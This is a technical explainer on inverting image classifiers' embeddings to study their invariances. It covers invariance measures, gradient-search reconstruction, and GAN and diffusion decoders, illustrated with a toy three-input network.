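# What image inversion reveals about the invariances and errors of neural networks

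## Classifiers, embeddings and invariance

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. The network turns the picture into a succession of lists of numbers before returning a category, and each list keeps some facts about the picture and loses others. Inversion means producing an image, called a reconstruction, from one of those lists. Comparing the reconstruction with the original picture gives some idea of what the network kept.

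### From pixels to a label

The input is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers. Most work on inversion concerns convolutional networks, in which an early layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each one responds at each place. These responses become the input to the next layer, and so on. An image's embedding at a given layer is the set of numbers that layer produces for it. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last embedding before the layer that computes the class scores has 2,048 numbers.

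The final layer converts that embedding into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and a network for the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 of them. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal and higher than those of all other classes. Changing an image so that it crosses this boundary changes its predicted class.

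During training, the network receives labelled images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the constants to make the labelled class more probable. Engineers usually also use data augmentation, which means altering the images at random, such as by cropping them or flipping them left to right, without changing the labels. A cat facing left and the same cat facing right are both labelled "cat", which pushes the network towards the same answer for both.

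In this literature, a prediction is "correct" if it matches the dataset's label and "incorrect" otherwise. Some labels are wrong, so matching the label is not always the same as being right about the picture.

### Invariance, with a network of three inputs

A network $f$ is invariant to a change $t$ if applying $t$ to an input never changes the embedding that $f$ outputs, that is, if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. The pre-image set of an embedding is the set of all inputs that the network maps to it. Equivalently, then, $f$ is invariant to $t$ if $x$ and $t(x)$ are always in the same pre-image set.

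A simple network might take three numbers as input: the brightness of the left half of a picture, the brightness of the right half, and a colour value. Its embedding is two numbers, (left + right, colour). The input (3, 1, 2) and its mirror image, (1, 3, 2), both give (4, 2). Swapping left and right doesn't change their sum, so the network is invariant to mirroring, and nobody can tell from the embedding alone which of the two pictures went in.

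We can turn it into a classifier by adding two classes, A and B, with logits left + right + colour for A and 3 + colour for B. The boundary between them lies where left + right equals 3.

| Input (left, right, colour) | Embedding | Logits (A, B) | Probability of A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (4, 2) | (6, 5) | 0.73 | A |
| (1, 3, 2) | (4, 2) | (6, 5) | 0.73 | A |
| (4, 0, 2) | (4, 2) | (6, 5) | 0.73 | A |
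| (3, 1, 7) | (4, 7) | (11, 10) | 0.73 | A |
| (1, 1, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 5) | 0.27 | B |

The third row belongs to the same pre-image set as the first two, although it is not a mirror image of either. Any transfer of brightness from one side to the other, not just mirroring, leaves the embedding unchanged.

In the fourth row, the label is insensitive to colour even though the embedding is not invariant to it. Changing the colour from 2 to 7 changes the embedding and the logits, but not the label or even the probability. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version of this. It splits a network into a feature extractor, which produces the embedding, and a classifier on top, and shows that the whole network can be invariant to a change even when neither part is. But if the embedding is exactly invariant, everything computed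 from it must be invariant too, because later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has discarded.

Then there is equivariance, where the embedding does change, but in step with the input. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write the embedding as a function $\phi$ and call it equivariant to a change $g$ if there is a map $M_g$ such that

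$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x) \quad \text{for all images } x.$$

Invariance is the special case in which $M_g$ leaves the embedding unchanged. Suppose the small network had (left − right, colour) as its embedding. Then (3, 1, 2) would give (2, 2), and its mirror image, (1, 3, 2), would give (−2, 2). Mirroring the input always flips the sign of the first number, so the embedding is equivariant to mirroring and still records which side was brighter. Lenc and Vedaldi's example is the histogram of oriented gradients, an older, hand-designed description of an image that lists edge directions cell by cell. Mirroring the image only rearranges that list.

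Lenc and Vedaldi point out that some $M_g$ always exists if the embedding loses no information about the image, because one can invert the embedding, change the image and embed it again. Equivariance is therefore only interesting when $M_g$ is simple, so they look for a linear $M_g$ that works for every image.

### Why anything but the class should survive

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reconstructed recognisable pictures from a classifier's logits. They present this as a puzzle because a perfect classifier needs to keep only the class of the picture. A black puppy in a field and a white poodle on a pavement are both dogs, so a network could fit its training data without error while discarding the field, the pavement and the colour of the coat.

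The small network suggests how a detail that classification doesn't need can survive in the logits. The colour value is added equally to the logits of both classes, so softmax cancels it. The colour therefore does not affect the training loss, and the network can discard it but does not have to. Experiments would be needed to show whether details survive in real networks for the same reason, since a list of 1,000 logits could retain them in other ways.

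Networks keep more information about an image than they need to classify it, which raises the question of what they do ignore. A second question is where their mistakes arise. When a network labels a picture of a dog "cat", the picture's embedding may already resemble that of a cat, or it may describe the dog well enough and the final step may put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. In the first case, reconstructions of misclassified images should look visibly different from those of correctly classified ones.

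### Testing for invariance directly

A more obvious way than inversion to find a network's invariances is to change the image and see whether the output changes.

Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied nine kinds of change to ImageNet pictures: shifting, rotating, stretching, zooming, brightness, contrast, fading to grey, blur and noise. They increased each change gradually and recorded the softmax output of two networks, AlexNet and a ResNet. The predictions stayed stable up to a threshold that depended on both the class and the kind of change. Pictures of oranges kept a constant softmax output at every angle, but a rotated orange is nearly the same picture, so some of the apparent invariance comes from the objects rather than the networks.

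Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, turned the same idea into a single score. For an image $I$ and a family of transformations $\mathcal{T}$, such as all rotations and rescalings, they look for the smallest transformation that changes the label:

$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\lVert I \rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I)$$

Here $e$ is the transformation that does nothing, $I_\tau$ is the transformed image, and a larger score means more invariance. Fawzi and Frossard define the distance $d$ as the length of the shortest path from the original to the transformed image through other transformed images, adding up the small changes along the way. Comparing pixels directly would be misleading, because once a shape no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further doesn't change how many pixels differ. Path length also puts shifts,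 rotations and rescalings on a common scale.

Accuracy was a poor guide to the invariance score. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network and a classifier built on fixed, hand-designed filters had almost the same error (0.7% and 0.8%), but scored 1.7 and 2.1 for invariance to shifts. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier with no built-in tolerance for movement, scored about 50% higher when transformed examples were added to its training data, and overtook the convolutional network, which had trained without them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small natural photographs, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly raised the invariance score. Even so, a hardly visible transformation was enough to change the three-layer network's label for a typical image.

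An invariance test based only on labels would give an unlimited score to a network that called every picture "cat". Kvinge and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Measured at the softmax output, untrained networks with random parameters were far more invariant to rotation than trained ones. They suspect that an untrained network does not respond much to its input. At the embedding, where they divide by the typical distance between different images, the untrained networks were less invariant than the trained ones.

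*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) also divides by ordinary variation, and applies its measure to single numbers inside the network. The measure computes how much a number varies when one image undergoes all the chosen transformations, averages that over images, and divides by how much the number varies from image to image under the same transformation. For example, suppose the small network receives the inputs (3, 1, 2) and (6, 0, 2), and the transformations are "leave alone" and "mirror". The sum left + right is 4 for the first input and 6 for the second, mirrored or not. It varies between images but not under mirroring, so its ratio is 0, which means invariance. The left brightness is 3 and 1 for the first input, and 6 and 0 for the second. Its variance averages 10 under mirroring and 2.5 between images, so its ratio is 4. A number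 that never changes would give zero over zero, so Quiroga and colleagues set its ratio to 1 by convention to avoid counting it as invariant.

A high ratio does not show whether the network lost the information or moved it somewhere else. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the two cases with two scores between 0 and 1. The equivariance score measures how well a linear map links the embeddings of the original and transformed images, and the invariance score measures how far the embedding's spatial layout also stays unchanged. Lin and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with mild rotations, shifts and rescalings. Equivariance started at about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. The thesis *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reports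 that deep networks acquire invariances gradually layer by layer. In the *SEIS* comparison, augmentation raised both scores in the deepest layers, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41.

On rotated digits, Kvinge and colleagues had instead found that equivariance in the hidden layers of ordinary convolutional networks did not grow during training with augmentation, and that the invariance seemed to arise in the final layers. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how they measured equivariance. Their main test for hidden layers assumes that each channel of an embedding rotates just as the picture does, so a network that encoded rotation in some other way would fail it. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) avoids this assumption by comparing the similarities among a batch of embeddings before and after the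 transformation. A mismatch rules out exact equivariance of the kind that only rotates or reflects the embedding, though a match does not prove it. By this measure, augmentation increased equivariance on most of the tasks tested, with image colouring as an exception.

In all of these methods, the tester still has to choose which input changes to try. Someone who tries only mirror flips on the small network will learn that it is invariant to them, but not that (4, 0, 2) also gives the same embedding. Kvinge and colleagues concede that their measure cannot handle changes of background, for which no one can write down a symmetry. Bunne and colleagues tried to automate the search by training an add-on to find the largest changes that left the classification intact, but it could choose only among affine changes of colour and geometry, such as shifts, rotations and stretches. Manitest's running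 time grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the family of changes. Fawzi and Frossard intend it for families with about six parameters or fewer, whereas a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values that can vary. Inversion starts from the embedding (4, 2) and looks for inputs that produce it, so the tester does not have to list the changes beforehand.

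## How an image is reconstructed from an embedding

There are two families of inversion methods. A search starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels until its embedding nearly matches the target. A decoder is a separate network that turns embeddings into images, after training on many images paired with their embeddings. With either, many different images may fit the embedding equally well, so something other than the embedding has to determine which one the method produces, and the methods differ mainly in what that is.

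### Searching for an image that fits

Looking for inputs that produce a given output is an old idea. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, list attempts going back to 1989. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers and added an explicit assumption about how real pictures look. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$ at the chosen layer, and $x_0$ for the original picture. The reconstruction is the image $x^*$ that makes this total as small as possible:

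$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The squared distance measures how far the candidate's embedding is from the target. The function $R$ is a regulariser, a penalty that is low for images that look natural by some simple measure and high for others. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The search has access to the original picture's embedding but not to its pixels.

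The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent. During training, backpropagation computes how each constant of a network should change. Here the constants stay fixed, and backpropagation computes how the total would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. Each pixel then changes by a small step in the direction that lowers the total. Mahendran and Vedaldi repeat this for a few hundred steps, adding nine tenths of the previous change to each new one, and then continue with steps a tenth of the size until the total settles.

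The small network from the previous section has the embedding (left + right, colour). If the target is (4, 2) and there is no regulariser, the total is (left + right − 4)² + (colour − 2)². A search that starts at (5, 1, 6) has the embedding (6, 6) and a total of 4 + 16 = 20. The slope is 4 for left, 4 for right and 8 for colour. If the search subtracts a quarter of each slope at every step, the first step takes it to (4, 0, 4), where the brightness, left + right, already matches the target. After that only the colour changes, to 3, then 2.5 and so on, and the search converges to (4, 0, 2).

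That answer depends on the starting point. The search always changes left and right by the same amount, because only their sum matters, so the difference between them stays at 4. A search from (2, 0, 6) would end at (3, 1, 2). One from (10, −4, 6) would end at (9, −5, 2), which has a negative brightness that no picture could have. The search never moves in a direction that leaves the embedding unchanged, so any noise in that direction at the start remains at the end.

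This holds only roughly for deep networks, because they are not linear, but the consequence is similar. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the result of a search depends strongly on its random start and, at $\lambda = 0$, does not resemble a natural image. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) report that as they gradually removed the regulariser, fine-grained random noise increasingly obscured the picture.

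Their 2014 method has two regularisers. One subtracts the average from the pixel values and adds up their sixth powers. A pixel twice as far from the average costs 64 times as much, so the penalty barely affects ordinary pixels but keeps extreme ones out. The other is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{V}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

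The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly abrupt changes are penalized. With $\beta = 1$, one jump of 10 between neighbours in a row adds the same penalty as ten steps of 1. If a network skips some positions in the image, the search can then match the embedding with isolated bright dots, which Mahendran and Vedaldi found in their reconstructions. With $\beta = 2$, the jump adds 100 and the ten steps still add 10, so the change spreads out. This removes the dots but also blurs real edges.

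In the small network, a penalty of $\lambda$(left − right)² with any positive $\lambda$ makes the search end at (2, 2, 2) from every starting point. The reconstruction looks stable, but its even brightness comes entirely from the regulariser. A regulariser can also move the reconstruction's embedding away from the target. With a penalty of 0.5(left² + right²), the minimum is at (1.6, 1.6, 2), whose embedding is (3.2, 2) instead of (4, 2).

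The weight of the regulariser is therefore a choice, and Mahendran and Vedaldi vary it by layer. In the 2016 version, they multiply the embedding distance by a constant $C$ instead of multiplying the regulariser by $\lambda$, so a small $C$ means a strong regulariser. For AlexNet they set $C$ to 300 in the early layers and reduce it to 1 in the deepest ones. The 13 participants in their test found reconstructions from very deep layers much easier to interpret with strong regularisation. But this means that reconstructions from different layers can differ in the strength of the natural-image prior as well as in the embedding. The 2016 version also shifts the candidate image by a few random pixels before each step, which gives crisper results.

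Because the result depends on the starting point, several searches for the same embedding find several members of its pre-image set, and the differences between them suggest which features of the image the embedding doesn't determine. This only works if every search gets about equally close to the target, since otherwise some of the variety comes from searches that got stuck. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches for each of 24 images. The errors, relative to the size of the embedding, varied by about 0.02 or less except at $C = 1$, the setting they prefer for the deepest layers. For that setting, they rely on re-encoding the reconstruction and checking its label.

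The search must start over for each embedding. Mahendran and Vedaldi use about 300 steps, which take from a few seconds to a few minutes on an ordinary processor, depending on the layer's depth, and roughly a tenth as long on a graphics processor (GPU). The method also needs gradients through the network under study.

### Decoders that minimise pixel error

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder to do the job instead. They passed ImageNet's training pictures through AlexNet, whose constants stayed fixed, and obtained a large set of pairs, each consisting of a picture $x$ and its embedding $\varphi = \Phi(x)$. The decoder $f$ then learned to predict the picture from the embedding by minimising the average squared error over all pixels:

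$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(\varphi) \rVert^2$$

The decoder is roughly a classifier in reverse. To invert AlexNet's 1,000 logits, it passes them through three layers of 4,096 numbers each and arranges the result as a 4 by 4 grid with 256 numbers at each position. It then doubles the grid's height and width five times, which gives 128 by 128 pixels. Each doubling inserts zeros between the values and slides filters over the result to fill the gaps. Every layer of AlexNet needs its own decoder, but a trained decoder reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds on a GPU, while Dosovitskiy and Brox report 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The decoder also does not need gradients through the network that produced the embedding.

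The squared error determines what such a decoder returns. Suppose that (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) are equally common among the training pictures and that no other training picture has the embedding (4, 2). The decoder receives only the embedding, so it must return the same output for both. If it returns (3, 1, 2), the error is 0 for one picture and 2² + 2² = 8 for the other, or 4 on average. If it returns (2, 2, 2), the error is 1² + 1² = 2 for both. No other output has a lower average error, so a least-squares decoder returns (2, 2, 2), which matches neither picture.

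In general, the squared error is smallest at the conditional mean,

$$\hat f(\varphi_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, x \mid \varphi = \varphi_0 \,\right],$$

the average of all natural images with that embedding, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. If (3, 1, 2) were three times as common as (1, 3, 2), the decoder would return (2.5, 1.5, 2). Where the possible pictures agree, their average is sharp, and where they differ, it is blurred. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore read the amount of blur as the level of invariance.

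Blur could also come from a decoder that is too weak to produce sharp pictures. In a comparison experiment, AlexNet's layers were trained together with a decoder of the same architecture, so that the embedding could adapt to reconstruction. The error from the deeper layers fell a great deal, although some blur remained. The decoder could evidently produce sharper pictures, so much of the lost detail was either missing from the original AlexNet embedding or hard to extract from it.

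An average of pre-images may not be a pre-image. In the small network, the average (2, 2, 2) has the right embedding only because the network does nothing but add. If the first number in the embedding were left² + right², both pictures would give 10, but their average would give 8.

The decoder learns its natural-image prior from the training pictures, with no hand-written penalty. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted histograms of oriented gradients computed from greyscale versions of the pictures. These embeddings contain no colour information, but the decoder often coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly. It left some regions grey where the colour was hard to predict, as with people, and sometimes produced a wrong colour.

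### Adding perceptual and adversarial losses

A pixel-by-pixel comparison punishes small displacements heavily. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, give the example of black and white stripes. If a reconstruction contains the right stripes but has them shifted by one stripe's width, every pixel is wrong, and a plain grey image has half the error. Their second decoder therefore minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

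$$a\,F + b\,A + c\,P$$

The weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$. The feature loss $F$, also known as a perceptual loss, compares the features that a fixed network computes for the original and the reconstruction. The network that worked best was AlexNet up to its fifth convolutional layer. Such layers respond strongly to edges and textures but not much to small shifts. But on its own, the feature loss has the same weakness as a search without a regulariser, because many unnatural images produce the same features as a natural one.

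The adversarial loss $A$ supplies the natural-image prior. It comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. A discriminator learns from real photographs and reconstructions to estimate the probability that a picture is real. The decoder's loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability for its reconstruction. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave the discriminator the embedding, so it could in principle detect a realistic picture that did not match the embedding.

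The image loss $P$ is the squared pixel error from the 2015 decoder, kept because it made training more stable. Training with the image loss alone produced pictures that were too smooth. With the image and adversarial losses but no feature loss, the pictures were sharp but showed objects that were not in the original, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blurred prediction does well on those two losses. Without the adversarial loss, the pictures were very noisy. Without the image loss, the method still worked well, apart from defects at the borders and less stable training.

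Getting back the picture and getting back the embedding are different goals. Dosovitskiy and Brox describe them as two kinds of inverse:

$$\Phi_L^{-1}(\Phi(x)) \approx x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi(\Phi_R^{-1}(\varphi)) \approx \varphi$$

The inverse $\Phi_L^{-1}$ should return the original picture, so it is judged by pixel error. The inverse $\Phi_R^{-1}$ can return any picture with the same embedding, so it is judged by embedding error. Both errors were measured at AlexNet's first fully connected layer, on a scale where 100% is the average distance between two unrelated test images. The search of Mahendran and Vedaldi had a pixel error of 80% but an embedding error of only 19%. A decoder trained with only the image loss had errors of 46% in the pixels and 79% in the embedding, and with all three losses they were 55% and 48%. Embedding error matters more for studying invariance, because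 the goal is to find pictures that differ from the original but have the same embedding.

This decoder still returns a single image per embedding. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered adding random noise as a second input so that it could produce several, but the loss would not reward variety, and the training data contain only one image for each embedding.

### Sampling instead of averaging

Another approach is to learn the whole distribution of images that fit an embedding and sample from it. Nash and colleagues do this with an autoregressive model, which generates an image one value at a time, each depending on the values before it. Given the embedding (4, 2), such a model would sample the left brightness first, drawing either 3 or 1. If it draws 3, the right brightness has to be 1. It would return (3, 1, 2) half the time and (1, 3, 2) the other half, and never (2, 2, 2).

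The decoder would not return (4, 0, 2) either, which has the same embedding but is absent from the training pictures. A sampling decoder therefore finds only the pre-images that its training data cover, whereas a search can find the others. If a change never appears among the samples, the change may alter the embedding, or real pictures may rarely vary in that way.

### The decoder of Teterwak and colleagues

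Teterwak and colleagues kept the adversarial loss, dropped the other two, and used noise to vary the output. They adapted BigGAN, an image generator published in 2018 that normally takes a class label and some random noise and produces a picture of that class. In place of the label, they gave it the 1,000 logits that a fixed classifier had computed for a particular picture. The reconstruction is

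$$\hat{x} = G(z, \epsilon),$$

where $z$ is the list of logits and $\epsilon$ is a list of 120 random numbers from a normal distribution. The same logits with different noise can give different pictures.

The generator $G$ first turns the noise into a 4 by 4 grid with 1,536 channels, each holding one value per grid cell. Each of four blocks then doubles the grid's width and height, until it is 64 pixels a side, while the number of channels falls to 192. A final layer converts these channels into red, green and blue. The resulting image has about twelve values for every logit.

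The logits do not enter as an ordinary input. They act on the generator through its batch normalisation layers, of which each block has three. Batch normalisation takes the values $y$ in one channel, subtracts their mean over all images in the current batch, and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which in most networks are the same for every image. Here two small networks compute them from the logits, separately for each channel of each layer:

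$$y' = \frac{y - \mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbb{S}[y]}\,\gamma(z) + \beta(z)$$

For instance, if a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 7 is first normalized to 1. If the logits give a scale of 3 and a shift of −1, the result is 2. If they give 0 for both, every value in the channel becomes 0, which switches the channel off for that image. The logits can thus strengthen or suppress channels at every stage, from the coarse layout to the fine detail.

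The discriminator receives a picture $\bar{x}$, which may be real or generated, together with the logits $z$. It returns a score, which should be high for a real picture and low for a generated one:

$$D(\bar{x}, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^{\top}\,\Psi(\bar{x})$$

Here $\Psi$ is a deep network that summarises the picture in 1,536 numbers. Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms. The first, $w_1^{\top}\Psi(\bar{x})$, does not involve the logits, so it can only measure whether the picture looks real. The second, $(W_2 z)^{\top}\Psi(\bar{x})$, measures whether the picture fits the logits. The matrix $W_2$ converts the logits into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the product is large if this vector and the summary point in similar directions.

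Suppose the summary of a picture has only two numbers, $\Psi = (2, 1)$, and that $w_1 = (1, 1)$. The realism term is then 3, whatever the logits. If the logits give $W_2 z = (3, -2)$, the matching term is 6 − 2 = 4 and the score is 7. If they give (−3, 2), the matching term is −4 and the score is −1. So a convincing picture of a cat can receive a low score when it is paired with the logits of a dog.

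The two networks minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(-1, D(\hat{x}, z)) - \min(1, D(x, z))\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat{x}, z)\right].$$

The discriminator lowers its loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ by raising the scores of real pictures and lowering those of reconstructions. Once a real picture scores above 1 or a reconstruction scores below −1, it adds nothing to the loss, so training focuses on the pairs that are still hard to separate. The generator lowers its loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ by raising the scores of its reconstructions. It has no other loss, so there are no relative weights to tune, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox had to balance three losses.

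No part of this objective compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel. If the original picture is (3, 1, 2) and the output is (1, 3, 2), with the first two values swapped, a squared-error loss is 8. The adversarial loss adds no penalty for the swap as long as the output looks real and fits the logits. This probably explains why noise is useful here, although Dosovitskiy and Brox expected it to fail in their decoder. Two of their three losses pull every output towards the original. The generator may still miss some possibilities, because GANs often learn only part of a distribution, so variation between samples is better evidence about the embedding than a lack of variation.

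The generator's output also never goes back through the classifier during training. The discriminator has to approximate the classifier by learning from examples which images match which logits. Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge that if the discriminator has not learned to detect some kind of variation, the reconstructions may not show how the classifier treats that variation.

Each of three ImageNet classifiers had a separate decoder, trained on the same pictures as the classifiers. Each training run took 250,000 steps, with 2,048 pictures per step. The classifiers received 64 by 64 pictures to match the size of the decoder's output, so the logits are computed from images that are already small.

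### Diffusion decoders

More recent decoders use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. During training, the model receives a picture $u_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$u_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases, so a larger $t$ means more noise. The model learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $u_t$. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the pictures do too. To turn the model into a decoder, one has to make the embedding influence this process.

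In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) condition a diffusion model on an embedding using the same method as Teterwak and colleagues. Their model, RCDM, reduces the 2,048 numbers of a ResNet-50 embedding to 512 and uses those to set the scale and shift of batch normalisation layers throughout the diffusion model. They train it on pairs of pictures and embeddings, without class labels. RCDM generates images of 256 by 256 pixels, and Bordes and colleagues note that autoregressive models had mostly stayed at 32 by 32.

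Bordes and colleagues then draw many samples for one embedding. They conclude that the embedding contains whatever all the samples share and lacks whatever varies. Training only optimizes the prediction of noise and doesn't check whether a finished sample has the right embedding, so they re-encode the samples to see whether the resulting embeddings are close to the original.

The last convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 produce a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and the network averages over the 49 positions to get the 2,048 numbers of the embedding. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) inverts the whole grid, which has 100,352 numbers and still records roughly where things are. The final layer computes the class scores from the average alone, so FeatInv can recover positions that the scores may not reflect.

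FeatInv also avoids training a diffusion model from scratch. It starts from MiniSD, a pretrained model that generates pictures from text, and keeps its weights fixed. A ControlNet, an add-on for steering such models with an additional input, copies parts of the model. Only these copies and the layers that connect them are trained. FeatInv enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to 32 by 32, converts the 2,048 numbers at each position into 320, and feeds the result to the copies, whose outputs are added to those of the original parts. The connecting layers start at zero, so the system initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model, and the embedding gains influence gradually during training.

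Training took 45 to 60 hours per classifier on two GPUs. Generating 10,000 pictures took about 12 hours on one GPU, or a little over 4 seconds each. The text prompt is always the same request for a high-quality, professional image, which may push the output towards a certain kind of photograph. Neukirch and colleagues chose the guidance scale, which sets how strongly generation follows its conditioning, to make the pictures as realistic as possible overall rather than to match the embeddings as closely as possible.

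Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, object that trained decoders are expensive and do not check how close the embedding of the output comes to the target. Their method needs no training and tests the embedding while it generates the picture. It uses Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, with an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, which a further fixed network expands into pixels. At each noise level, the method goes through these steps:

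1. Predict the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current state and estimate the finished result, $\hat u = (u_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
2. Expand this estimate into a picture and compute its embedding with the network under study.
3. Measure the squared distance between this embedding and the target, and compute how the distance would change with each number in $u_t$.
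4. Rescale this gradient to the size of the predicted noise, cap its extreme values, and add four times the result to the predicted noise.
5. Remove some noise as usual, using the altered prediction.

The estimate in step 1 comes from solving the first equation for $u_0$. For example, if $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the clean value is 2 and the noise value is 1, then the noisy value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.87 × 1, or about 1.87. If the model predicts a noise of 0.8 instead of 1, the estimate is about 2.35, which is wrong but close enough to guide the reconstruction. In step 4, the gradient points towards a worse match, so treating it as noise and removing it improves the match.

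One pass through the noise levels did not bring the embedding close enough to the target, so Shirahama and colleagues put noise back and repeat each step. They run each of the first five steps, which fix the layout of the picture, 1,000 times and each later step 8 times. If the sampler takes 1,000 steps, that comes to 12,960 rounds per image. They keep the picture that matched best at any point in the run.

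Like Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, this one searches for an image using a natural-image prior, but the prior comes from a diffusion model. Different starting noise can lead to different pictures. An ideal sampling decoder would produce (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) half the time each, but this method isn't guaranteed to.

| Method | Output for one embedding | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Mahendran and Vedaldi | One image per starting point | No training; about 300 steps per image | Gradients through the network; real pictures have few extreme pixels and change smoothly |
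| Pixel-loss decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox | An average of the fitting pictures | Training for each layer; then about 5 milliseconds per image | New pictures resemble the training pictures |
| Three-loss decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox | One sharp image | Training for each layer, with loss weights to tune; then one pass per image | As above; the comparison network and the discriminator register what matters |
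| BigGAN decoder, Teterwak and colleagues | Samples, one per noise vector | 250,000 training steps per classifier; then one pass per image | New pictures resemble the training pictures; the discriminator learns which pictures fit which logits |
| RCDM, Bordes and colleagues | Samples | Training a whole diffusion model per embedding type; many denoising steps per image | New pictures resemble the training pictures |
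| FeatInv, Neukirch and colleagues | Samples | 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs per classifier; then about 4 seconds per image | The pretrained model covers the relevant pictures; the embedding is a spatial grid |
| Guided diffusion, Shirahama and colleagues | The best match from each run | No training; thousands of rounds per image | Gradients through the network; the pretrained model covers the relevant pictures |

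## What the embedding contains and what the decoder adds

Suppose a photograph shows a red car on the left side of a street, and so does its reconstruction. It is tempting to conclude that the embedding records the car's colour and position. For any detail D, this argument has three premises:

1. Both the original picture and the reconstruction have D.
2. The decoder had no information about this particular picture except its embedding.
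3. The decoder would not have produced D if the embedding had not recorded it.

Anyone can check whether a detail D appears in both the original picture and its reconstruction. If the decoder did not train on that picture, which it might have memorised, the embedding is its only source of information about that particular picture. Even then, a match does not prove that the embedding contains D. The decoder has learned from many other pictures what pictures usually look like, and it may supply D from this natural-image prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search method uses such a prior deliberately. They write that classifiers discard a lot of low-level information, and that they restrict the search to natural-looking images to recover part of it.

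The small network from the earlier sections, whose embedding is (left + right, colour), shows how the argument can fail. If every training picture is brighter on the left, the decoder is trained on the embedding (4, 2) paired with (3, 1, 2) but never with (1, 3, 2), so it returns (3, 1, 2). It will identify the brighter side correctly in every new picture from the same source, although the embedding has no record of the side. The mistake appears only with a picture that is brighter on the right, such as (1, 3, 2), for which the decoder again returns (3, 1, 2). If nine in ten pictures were brighter on the left, a decoder that always put the brightness there would be right 90% of the time, so a 90% success rate would be no evidence that the embedding records the side.

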